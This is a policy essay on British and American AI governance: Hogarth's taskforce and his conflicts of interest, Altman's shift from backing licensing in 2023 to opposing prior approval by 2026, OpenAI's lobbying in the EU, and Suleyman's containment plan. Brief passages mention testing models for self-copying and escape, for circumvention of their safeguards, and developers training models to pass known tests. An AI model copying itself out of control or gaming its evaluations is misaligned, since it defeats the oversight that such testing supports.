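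In May 2023, Sunak met the three chief executives. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), describes the risks they discussed as "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that the executives argued that month that Britain could lead an international summit. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak persuaded each of them to let British officials test new models before release. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME that Sunak also asked why the executives had signed a statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The organizers did not publish that statement until six days after the meeting, so either Sunak had seen it early or these people misremembered.

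At the Bletchley Park summit, China and the United States both endorsed a declaration on the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Ritchie and colleagues count 29 signatories, including the European Union. Governments and companies also agreed to work together on testing, and the summit commissioned a regular scientific report, which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, went on to lead. The Institute for Government (2023), a think tank, noted that critics had complained beforehand about a short guest list and a "doom-laden focus". After the summit, it concluded in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that the prime minister had come away with concrete announcements that nobody could have taken for granted.

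### Hogarth's shares and his critics

Hogarth's portfolio was a serious problem for someone in his post. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) judged that four of his holdings fell directly within the taskforce's work: Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera. Anthropic and Stability AI build foundation models. Conjecture and Lakera work on AI safety and security, so heavy government spending on safety might have enlarged their market.

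DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* sets out strict terms for Hogarth's role as chair of the taskforce. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and in Faculty, an AI company outside the taskforce's scope. He received the price as of June 2023, when he became chair, so he gained nothing from any later rise in the shares' value. He kept his shares in Stability AI but arranged to make no personal gain from them. He took no salary and agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest.

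These sacrifices are better evidence of Hogarth's sincerity than anything in his essay, and they go well beyond what the public could see in Schmidt's case. However, he remained a partner at Plural. He promised to keep out of the fund's decisions on companies within the institute's scope, except for interests he held only as a passive minority investor.

The public could not check most of this at the time. In October 2023 the department's top civil servant, Munby (2023), told the peers that the agreement was commercially sensitive and that she would not publish it. The peers questioned Hogarth in public and Munby in private, and found no suggestion of a link between his investments, his appointment and the later changes in policy. But they objected that the government had set no deadline for confirming that he had completed the agreed steps, and they asked for a public statement within six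 months of any such appointment. Practice seems to have improved since. In August 2026 Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) publicly described a new managing partner's interests and how officials chose her.

The Citizens (2023), a campaigning journalism group, called the taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest". Most of its evidence concerned Hogarth's colleagues. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had co-founded an investment company that took money from two founders of DeepMind. Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) reported that the department did not answer when asked whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. Bengio's research institute had accepted millions of dollars from Google. These ties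 differ considerably in strength, since a past grant to an institute gives its director much less to gain from a decision than shares would.

The Citizens also argued that large technology companies promote distant catastrophes to draw attention away from present harms and to shut out competitors. Andreessen Horowitz made the same point about competitors to the peers, warning of a "government-protected cartel". That has not happened so far, because the taskforce and the institute never had the power to license models or block their release, so small developers have not needed anyone's permission to compete.

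The complaint about attention has more support. Within three months of Hogarth's appointment, the government disbanded its AI Council and the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which both had wider remits. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the peers that ministers had "pivoted" to a narrow focus on safety and security risks. Camrose replied that the government had closed the two bodies to become more agile and had not lost interest in their subjects. The peers largely agreed with Hall. They praised the summit but concluded that the government was moving too far towards a narrow view of safety, and they asked it to appoint ethicists and social scientists to advise the institute.

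### Testing without binding rules

The institute allowed the government to examine frontier models for itself, which it could not do before. TIME reported that by January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, including Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. Staff checked whether a model could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, whether it could act on its own over many steps, and how easily a user could get around its safeguards. The government expected to give the institute about £400 million by the end of the decade.

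British officials needed the companies' consent to get access to their models. They first asked for the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which amount to the model itself. The companies refused because a leak would give away their most valuable property and other governments would ask for the same. Officials dropped the request and admitted in private that it had been a mistake. The two sides settled on testing the models remotely, on the companies' own computers. The companies agreed not to record the tests, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass them. The testers agreed not to type in classified information. They would ask about a harmless virus, for example, and judge from the answer whether the model could give the same help with a dangerous one.

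Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that such tests can find dangers but cannot rule them out. The institute often keeps its results and the companies' responses private, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the testing makes models safer. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has praised the institute for moving "as quickly as a tech startup". His praise may reflect the staff's skill, but companies also have little reason to dislike the institute when it cannot give them orders.

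The essay asked for much more than inspection, but nothing like the island it proposed exists, and the government did not slow the AI race. Shortly before the summit, Sunak said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", but he declined to rush into regulation, asking how Parliament could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand.

Peter Kyle, then the Labour opposition's technology spokesman, called him an "inaction man" and demanded binding requirements. Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the "handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. Kyle became technology secretary and began to speak of showing "a sense of humility" toward companies that outspend the British state on innovation. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the government feared losing American investment. In the House of Lords' *Artificial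 Intelligence* (2025), peers were still asking in July 2025 how Parliament would scrutinize a future bill.

Those rules still do not exist. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use, which was already government policy before Hogarth wrote his essay (House of Lords, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). A developer can therefore face action from a data protection or financial regulator over how people use its model, but no British law sets safety conditions for training or releasing a frontier model. When peers raised AI and national security in June 2026, the minister pointed to a cyber security bill that would bring data centres under regulation (House of Lords, *Artificial Intelligence*).

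The AI Security Institute has become mainly a research and advisory body. It tests models, advises ministers and has issued guidance with the National Cyber Security Centre on preparing defences for frontier AI. In mid-2026 it published work on a weakness in standard tests, which limit how much computing power an AI agent may use. The measured capabilities changed when its researchers raised the limit, so a test with a tight limit can misrepresent what a model can do. Around the same time, Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on collaborating on advanced AI.

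The institute changed its name in February 2025, just as the government made an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, as Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. Hogarth was still chair, but he had agreed long before to give up his Anthropic shares. The government, rather than Hogarth, now had a conflict of interest, because it wanted Anthropic's help with public services while its institute tested Anthropic's models.

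### How much the essay mattered

Based on timing alone, the essay could have influenced the taskforce's turn to safety but not its creation. Five weeks after the essay appeared, Novara Media's *God-Like AI Is Closer Than You Think. Aaron Meets Ian Hogarth* (2023) still introduced the danger as one that political elites had ignored. Sunak met the chief executives three days later.

The official texts show little sign of Hogarth's influence. The government funded safety research, as he had wanted, but many other people were asking for that too. His most distinctive idea, the island, does not appear in policy. Early access to models came from Sunak's talks with the companies. Even under Hogarth, the taskforce put nearer dangers, such as cyberattacks and engineered pathogens, ahead of the superintelligence he had written about.

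Officials did not credit the essay either. In June 2023, Sunak attributed his interest in safety to warnings from "the very pioneers of AI", a phrase that fits scientists and laboratory heads better than an investor like Hogarth. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* praised Hogarth's business experience and annual reports but did not mention the essay.

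Britain would probably have set up some kind of AI testing body without Hogarth's essay, because Downing Street was under plenty of other pressure. ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users by early 2023, the open letter had come up in Parliament, and the prime minister had discussed existential risk in person with three chief executives. Sunak also wanted a global role for Britain after Brexit, and a Lords committee had proposed an international summit on AI as early as 2018. Other governments acted without Hogarth in charge. The United States set up its own safety institute at the same time as Britain, and the European Union passed binding rules in 2024.

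Without Hogarth, the British institute might have been weaker. It had around ten times the budget of its American counterpart and hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Hogarth had begun recruiting as soon as he was appointed. The essay probably helped Hogarth, a well-connected investor, get the job by making him known for taking the danger seriously, but he influenced policy mostly through his work after he was appointed.

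## Sam Altman's testimony to Congress, 2023 to mid-2026

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the United States Senate to require companies to hold a licence for very powerful AI models and to let officials revoke it. OpenAI had become the best-known AI company in the world after releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. On 24 May, Altman was one of three chief executives who discussed AI with Rishi Sunak, whose government never tried such licensing. Two years later, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

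### The plan of May 2023

On 16 May 2023, Altman testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In his written statement (included with a transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI*, 2023), he suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above some level of capability. Companies would have to test these models before release, let outsiders test them too, and publish the results.

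Altman did not mention a new agency in that statement. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who has founded AI companies, was the first witness to propose one. Senator Lindsey Graham then asked Altman whether he agreed, and Altman said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic". When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms, Altman began with "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Under his proposal, the agency could revoke licences and would set safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before release. One would check whether the model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit the results.

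Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold for requiring a licence should be. Altman said the easiest measure would be computing power, meaning the number of calculations used to train a model. Officials can know that number before training starts, but can measure a model's capabilities only once it exists. He still preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to change people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for models approaching artificial general intelligence, not for what models could do at the time. By that reasoning, GPT-4, the model OpenAI was then selling, would not have needed a licence.

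Altman was much vaguer about remedies that could have cost OpenAI money sooner. He told Senator Dick Durbin that he did not yet know the right rules on legal liability. When Senator Marsha Blackburn asked him to promise not to train models on musicians' work without their consent, he said creators should benefit but made no promise. He also rejected the six-month pause that Hogarth and Marcus had endorsed. He said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so within six months, but that any decision to stop should be based on safety tests rather than a fixed period.

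Altman described the danger carefully. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs. Altman responded by talking about jobs. When Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He did not mention extinction, although two weeks later he signed the statement that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

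Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. He replied that he was paid enough for health insurance and had "no equity in OpenAI". In December 2024 he told The Free Press, a news site, that he had a sliver of equity through an old investment fund. He would have had a conflict of interest even without shares, because his position depended on the company he was asking Congress to regulate. But he had less to gain from OpenAI's share price than most founders would.

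### Praise, private meetings and a warning about capture

The evening before the hearing, Altman had dinner at the Capitol with about 60 members of the House and demonstrated ChatGPT. CNBC reported that the hosts were Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Mike Johnson, a Republican who became speaker that October. Altman had also met senators in private. At the hearing, Blumenthal thanked him and IBM's witness for doing so and for "helping to guide what we're going to do".

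Durbin called the hearing historic because he could not recall large companies pleading for regulation before. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the new agency, and he replied, "I love my current job." Senator Cory Booker called Altman a unicorn. Even Marcus, his main critic in the room, said that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious to someone sitting beside him. Altman's status influenced senators from both parties, a channel of influence that experts later described to Wei and colleagues.

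Marcus also gave the clearest warning about regulatory capture. When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Marcus said that Congress might appear to act while achieving nothing except to "keep out the little players", because only large companies could bear the burden. He had already complained that the companies' preferred plan amounted to "trust us", and that OpenAI, to his knowledge, had not submitted to the independent audits it said were important. Altman had told the senators that OpenAI used independent audits before releases. The closest example in his written statement was a preliminary evaluation in which the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, looked at whether GPT-4 could act autonomously.

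Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, thought an agency would probably end up under the control of the companies it supervised, and preferred to let people sue. Blumenthal warned that the companies would "run circles around" any agency without money and scientists of its own. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency, so the industry was not united behind Altman's plan. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as hiring and credit.

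Altman had raised the danger to small companies just before Marcus did. He said that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that Congress should avoid burdens "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". Exempting smaller companies makes regulatory capture a less likely motive, though it would not have protected a well-funded newcomer trying to train a frontier model. Altman also told Booker that having few companies at the frontier had benefits as well as dangers, because there would be fewer to watch.

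### What Washington did next

The federal government took up parts of this plan over the following year, but never the licence itself.

| Response | What matches the testimony | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Internal and external testing before release; public reports on what models can and cannot do | No agency, licence or penalty |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Licences from an independent body; testing before release; audits | Would cover models like GPT-4 and risky uses such as facial recognition; adds a right to sue |
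| Senator Schumer's forums, September to December 2023 | General agreement that government should have a role | The resulting plan proposes no licensing agency |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | A computing threshold; government standards for testing; test results go to officials | Companies report but do not need permission |

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, made the voluntary commitments at the White House on 21 July. They also promised to protect their model weights and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. This was consistent with Altman's testimony, in which he told Blumenthal that companies had responsibilities "no matter what Congress does". However, the commitments gave nobody the power to stop a model's release.

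Blumenthal and Hawley's framework of 8 September came closest to what Altman had described. It would have required developers of advanced general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent oversight body. The senators gave GPT-4 as an example of such a model, though Altman thought it needed no licence. They also wanted to let people sue AI companies, as Hawley had proposed at the hearing, and to impose strict conflict-of-interest rules on the new body's staff to guard against regulatory capture. Congress did not enact the framework.

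Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine private forums on AI. Altman, Musk, Schmidt and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta attended the first, along with union leaders and civil rights advocates. Schumer said afterwards that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI. Hawley stayed away and complained that the Senate was asking monopolists how to help them make more money. In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues published a proposal to spend 32 billion dollars a year on civilian AI research, the figure Schmidt's commission had used. They left most questions about regulation to the Senate's committees.

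President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its security measures and the results of its safety tests. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4, so the threshold was roughly five times that amount. This fits Altman's view that the rules should apply to future models, and the reporting requirement resembled the "registration" he had offered as an alternative to licensing. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The government's testing institute remained, and the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

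Several of these ideas did not start with Altman. Welch had proposed a federal regulator for digital companies in 2022, and Schumer had announced his effort on AI in April 2023. Altman's written statement mentions a discussion with the president and vice president earlier in May, so the White House was already talking to the companies. The shared details are slightly better evidence of his influence. Biden's officials used a computing threshold and, like Altman, singled out models that could help people make biological weapons, but researchers inside and outside the companies were proposing similar definitions that summer. His influence is most plausible in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, since the two senators had led the hearing, though Graham and Marcus had also argued there for licences or an agency. Altman helped set the agenda by accepting licensing for his own company, which made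 the idea respectable, but no statute resulted.

### Leach's study of six Senate hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for a less visible effect, on how senators think about AI. The study covers all six "Oversight of AI" hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified at the second hearing, in July 2023. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then did a thematic analysis, marking passages of up to six lines, grouping them into themes, and writing memos about the ideas that witnesses and senators shared.

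Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and puts the industry's share at ten of sixteen, but the study's own list has 21 names. Eight of them (38 percent) worked only for technology companies. The share rises to 52 percent with the three people whom Leach places partly in the industry, and to 62 percent with two former insiders, Helen Toner, who had sat on OpenAI's board, and William Saunders, who had left its technical staff. Neither Toner nor Saunders came to speak for OpenAI. "Overwhelmingly" is too strong, though companies had more witnesses than any other group.

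Leach found three recurring narratives. The first is that AI will bring enormous benefits, such as curing cancer, which make its present harms seem acceptable. The second is that AI is inevitable. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Booker used the same image. Leach calls the third "AI nationalism", the idea that American companies build technology that carries American values, so strict rules would be foreign to the country and would help China. Schmidt had been making a similar argument to Congress since 2019.

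The study shows how rarely senators considered limiting AI development itself, but it is weaker evidence that industry witnesses gave them these ideas. Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally used the same image at the third, in September. In opening remarks, before any witness had testified, Blumenthal mentioned cures for cancer and Durbin called AI's potential "enormous". Company representatives may have persuaded them in earlier private meetings, but the transcripts can't show that.

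Leach also does not report using a second coder. Studies of this kind often have two people code the same passages separately and compare their results, because a single reader may find what they expect. Leach started with theories about how powerful groups shape what others believe, and looked for narratives that industry dominated. The study gives typical quotations but does not count how often each narrative appeared or how often anyone contradicted it.

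Leach cites Altman's wish that new laws should not stop innovation by smaller companies, and treats it as part of a case for "unfettered AI development". In the transcript, Altman says almost immediately afterwards that some systems need to be "licensed in a very intense way". Another coder might well have made licensing a fourth theme. Blumenthal is also hard to fit into Leach's argument. He believed AI would keep advancing and said in July that a pause was not going to happen, but he still wanted regulation and proposed licences about six weeks later.

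### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

In June 2023, a month after Altman's testimony, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had been asking for lighter rules in Europe. His story drew on documents he had obtained from the European Commission under freedom of information rules. Most of the lobbying had taken place in 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

In September 2022 the European Union was drafting its AI Act, which places the heaviest duties, such as human oversight and documentation, on "high-risk" systems. That month OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. On this view, most of the duties would fall on the customers. OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have treated systems as high-risk if they produced text or images that people could mistake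 for human work. It argued that a separate rule requiring labels would be enough.

The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain that amendment, but it did put separate duties on the makers of foundation models, which OpenAI said it supported. OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for its comments, that the draft had changed substantially since then, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so OpenAI was not solely responsible for the result.

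On the day he met Sunak, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

The documents show that OpenAI wanted stricter rules for hypothetical models than for the products it was selling, and that it asked lawmakers to weaken a binding text they were considering. They do not prove that Altman misled the Senate, because he could have believed both that GPT-3 was fairly harmless and that much stronger models should need a licence.

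### From licences to "disastrous"

Altman next testified to Congress on 8 May 2025, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on how to beat China. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential. The committee's chair, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be if America followed Europe and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous", according to the machine transcript on Coconote, a note-taking site.

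Tech Policy Press' *Transcript Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness* summarizes Altman's answer to Cruz as opposition to making developers vet their systems before release. That overstates it, because Cruz had asked about government approval, not company testing. Cruz's question was also loaded. Even so, requiring a licence before a company can release a model is a form of prior approval, and Altman did not say that he had once proposed such a licence.

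He was also cautious about weaker measures. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes mostly voluntary standards, to support the development of AI standards. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave all said yes. Altman's written statement in 2023 had praised NIST's work on managing AI risks.

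Altman was willing to accept some regulation. Brown (2025) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress* that he said it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of state rules, but that he would accept a single "light touch" federal framework. OpenAI had already opposed California's SB 1047 the year before. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether having no rules at all would work for him, Altman said no. In the same answer, quoted by the AI commentator Zvi in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, he said he had grown more afraid that policy could go too far "as I've learned more about how the world works".

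Cruz immediately used the answer in an interview, reported in Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, saying that all four witnesses had agreed heavy-handed regulation would be disastrous. Opponents of licensing could now point out that the head of OpenAI agreed with them, as supporters had in 2023.

By June 2026 Altman was making a more detailed case. On 2 June President Trump signed an order inviting companies to submit new models for up to 30 days of government testing before full release, and Altman arrived in Washington the same week. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reported, citing a company statement, that he would argue against requiring government approval for new models and ask Congress for more money for testing at the Commerce Department. OpenAI also wanted the department to hire specialists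 in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) described this as a request for the capacity to evaluate models without the authority to block them.

Altman had also wanted expert testing in 2023, including tests for help with biological weapons, but his 2026 plan dropped the agency's power to refuse or withdraw a licence. That power matters most when a company and its testers disagree. If government scientists found that a model gave useful help with a dangerous virus, and the company thought its safeguards were good enough, the agency could withhold the licence under the 2023 plan, whereas under the 2026 plan the scientists could only advise and the company could release the model anyway.

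Public reports might put some pressure on a company in that position. But on 26 June, the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) asked White House officials about reports that CAISI was under orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If it was under such orders, more money for testing would have given the public very little information.

OpenAI soon faced something like the approval it had argued against. The administration asked it to limit the release of its next models, GPT-5.6, to selected partners. Altman told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to The Information, as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that the company announced a public release in July after officials gave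 the go-ahead. Altman said it was "good" that the government was testing new models, but attached a condition about how the process worked. On 29 July he told reporters that he supported federal AI legislation, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026). A formal licence with published criteria would arguably have been easier for OpenAI to plan around than informal pressure from the White House.

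### Why he changed his position

Altman attributes the change to having learned more, and some evidence supports him. Chinese developers were much closer to American ones in 2025 than in 2023, so delaying an American model could erase more of the American lead. He could also point to European rules, which he blamed for delaying releases there. But he had already warned the Senate in 2023 that regulation might let China catch up, and he proposed licences anyway.

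Yet by Altman's own reasoning, new evidence of danger had strengthened the case for licensing. In 2023 he had said that licences were for models more capable than GPT-4, and had named the ability to help create new biological agents as a possible threshold. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating one of its products as potentially able to help novices make known biological weapons, and added safeguards. That capability is still short of his example, but much closer to it than GPT-4's was.

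The change in politics explains more. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster Zvi quotes, pointed out that senators discussed how to rein in AI when Altman testified under Biden, and how to build more of it when he testified under Trump. Zvi's main guess is that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. The transcripts partly support this, because Altman tended to agree with whoever was questioning him. He accepted Graham's proposed agency in 2023 and Cruz's objection to prior approval in 2025. At the second hearing he also told Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, that risk-based regulation made a lot of sense.

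Still, the change began before Trump won the election. On the All-In podcast in May 2024, Altman continued to favour an international agency for the most powerful systems but said he was very nervous about regulatory overreach. OpenAI opposed the Californian bill that August. In June 2026, Altman argued against mandatory approval even though the administration was becoming more willing to intervene. Politics probably had more effect on how bluntly he spoke than on which policies he wanted.

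OpenAI's commercial position fits the whole period better. In May 2023 the company had a clear lead, no immediate plans to train GPT-5 and, by Altman's account, so few chips that it would have liked people to use ChatGPT less. A licence for some later model would have cost it very little. Investors valued OpenAI at about $29 billion that spring and at $300 billion two years later. By then it had several close rivals and was building huge data centres in Texas, and each month of delay before a release was expensive. Devdiscourse's *Sam Altman Resists AI Approval Policies* (2026) linked his stance that June to how federal requirements would affect OpenAI's profits as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The same motive would account for the lobbying in Brussels, which came before either hearing and concerned a product already on sale.

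Altman may still have been sincere in 2023. He had written about the danger of superhuman AI in 2015, before OpenAI had anything to sell, and people can find reasons to give up a sincere belief when it starts to work against their interests. His retreat also counts against the simplest version of the capture theory, that he wanted licences mainly to keep competitors out, because he would then have had more reason to want them in 2025, when there were more competitors. He seems to have decided that delays to OpenAI's own models would hurt the company more than a barrier to competitors would help it.

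## Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave and the idea of containment

Mustafa Suleyman, like Altman, was running a company that built large AI models when he asked governments to license them in 2023. He had co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and worked as a vice president at Google before starting Inflection AI with the investor Reid Hoffman and the researcher Karén Simonyan. Unlike Altman, who made his case in answers to senators, Suleyman made his in a book, *The Coming Wave*, written with the publisher Michael Bhaskar. It came out on 5 September 2023, and Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) reported that Eric Schmidt launched it in New York. The book presents a theory of why people rarely manage to stop a technology, then a ten-step plan for doing so.

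### The argument of the book

The plan's goal is containment, which Suleyman (2025) defines in *From the Page*, an excerpt from the book, as the ability to control or limit a technology, and to shut it down if necessary, both during development and after release. A government with this ability could still let a technology spread, as long as it could reverse that decision later.

Suleyman starts by arguing that inventors soon lose control of what they make. Thomas Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and was horrified that most buyers wanted music. Refrigerator makers damaged the ozone layer unintentionally. Suleyman calls such results "revenge effects". Worley notes in a review titled *The Coming Wave* that Suleyman counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies and says they all spread across the globe.

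Suleyman expects AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, to spread even faster. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs outline his reasons in *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024). AI has uses in almost every field, improves very quickly and acts with growing autonomy. It also lets a small group do damage that once required an army or a large industry. Equipment is getting cheaper too, so hobbyists can already set up biology laboratories, much as programmers once started companies in garages.

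Suleyman also thinks the incentives to keep developing the technologies are too strong. *Book review*, a mostly favourable piece on the forum LessWrong, lists three: profit, states' need to protect themselves from each other, and competition for prestige. Only governments could resist all three, and Suleyman believes that governments are already fragile and that the new technologies will weaken them further by giving more power to small groups. He therefore fears both an uncontrollable catastrophe and the dystopia that frightened governments might create by using mass surveillance to prevent one.

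Suleyman presents the nation state as the main victim. He mentions a risk to the survival of the species only much later in the book, and in a 2023 interview he said that the obsession with superintelligence had distracted policymakers from more practical dangers. He focuses more on who can get hold of a powerful tool than on whether the tool might act against everyone, including the company that made it.

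The first chapter is called "Containment Is Not Possible", and the last two are "Containment Must Be Possible" and "Ten Steps Toward Containment". The word "must" conveys how bad failure would be but gives no reason to expect success. Suleyman comes close to admitting this when he writes that the evidence against containment is compelling and adds, "temperamentally I remain an optimist".

### The ten steps and who would have to take them

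| Step | What Suleyman proposes | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety | An "Apollo program" of research on AI safety and biosafety | Researchers, with money from governments and companies |
| 2. Audits | Checks that safety measures work as intended | Companies and outside inspectors |
| 3. Choke points | Slowing development, perhaps through export controls | Governments and the few makers of advanced chips |
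| 4. Makers | Critics should help to build the technology | Critics and engineers |
| 5. Businesses | Companies should combine profit with a public purpose | Founders, boards and investors |
| 6. Governments | States should build technology themselves and set standards | National governments |
| 7. Alliances | An equivalent of the nuclear treaties | Governments acting together, including rivals |
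| 8. Culture | Openness about failures, as in aviation | Everyone who works on frontier technology |
| 9. Movements | Public pressure for containment | Citizens |
| 10. Coherence | Making the other nine steps reinforce each other | Nobody in particular |

Governments would have to take steps three, six and seven of Suleyman's plan, and audits would have little force without laws behind them. Yet he describes these governments as fragile. His plan would work only if they were much stronger than most of the book suggests, and if they are as fragile as he says, it fails at its most important steps.

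The reviewers mostly doubted that anyone would carry out the plan. Worley, a captain in the US Air Force, thought most of the steps were "grandiose and largely unattainable", and Qureshi (2023) called the proposal thorough but repeated the description of it as a "utopian dream". Mitcham and Fuchs objected to Suleyman's constant use of "we", which can mean the authors, the industry, the West or all of humanity. Suleyman anticipated this objection. He concedes that there is no "we" able to act, and his ninth step is to build one.

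Mitcham and Fuchs also rejected the comparison with Apollo because, unlike putting a person on the Moon, making AI safe across many countries is not a well-defined problem. The LessWrong reviewer had a related worry, that a single central programme could discourage new approaches while researchers still disagree about how to give an AI goals. But Mitcham and Fuchs viewed the sixth and seventh steps more favourably, and saw lawmakers in Europe and the United States beginning to attempt them.

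The fourth step deserves more suspicion than most reviewers gave it. Suleyman writes that "credible critics must become practitioners", which is convenient for someone who runs an AI company, because it makes building AI a condition for being taken seriously about its dangers. The LessWrong reviewer remarked that this advice depends on controversial assumptions that Suleyman doesn't adequately explain. The most likely one is that the technology is inevitable, in which case critics who stay outside the companies give up any influence over it.

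### Do the historical cases support inevitability?

Suleyman's examples of failed containment include Ottoman restrictions on printing, attempts to stop the crossbow and the flying shuttle (an eighteenth-century weaving device), and resistance to foreign technology by Tokugawa Japan and China's Qianlong emperor. According to the P2P Foundation's paraphrase in *Technological Containtment*, none of these attempts worked in the long run.

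Suleyman's list of 24 general-purpose technologies can't show that technologies always spread, because economists give that name only to technologies that spread widely. Any invention a society suppressed would be missing from the list. Mitcham and Fuchs add that professional historians would find the metaphor of waves simplistic.

The phrase "in the long run" also obscures how long a delay can last. Printing in Arabic script remained rare in the Ottoman Empire for more than two centuries after Gutenberg, and Tokugawa Japan limited foreign contact for about as long. These policies had serious drawbacks, and few people would want to copy them, but by Suleyman's own definition they slowed a technology down. His third step requires only time. If AI safety research needs 20 years, a 20-year delay would be a success, even if containment eventually failed.

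One of the excerpt's examples suggests that containment can work. Refrigerator makers released chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase them out, and the ozone layer has been recovering. Containment was easier in that case because industry had substitutes to sell, and no such substitute exists for a frontier model.

Nuclear weapons are the most important test of containment. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and nine have them today. Suleyman treats this as a partial exception, because the weapons are extremely expensive, difficult to build and obviously lethal, and because luck averted several disasters. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, also writes that humanity has been fortunate so far, and adds that it cannot expect the same with AI beyond its control (Browne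 2026). Unlike Suleyman, he concludes that governments should agree to prohibit superintelligence because no state has an interest in anyone building it.

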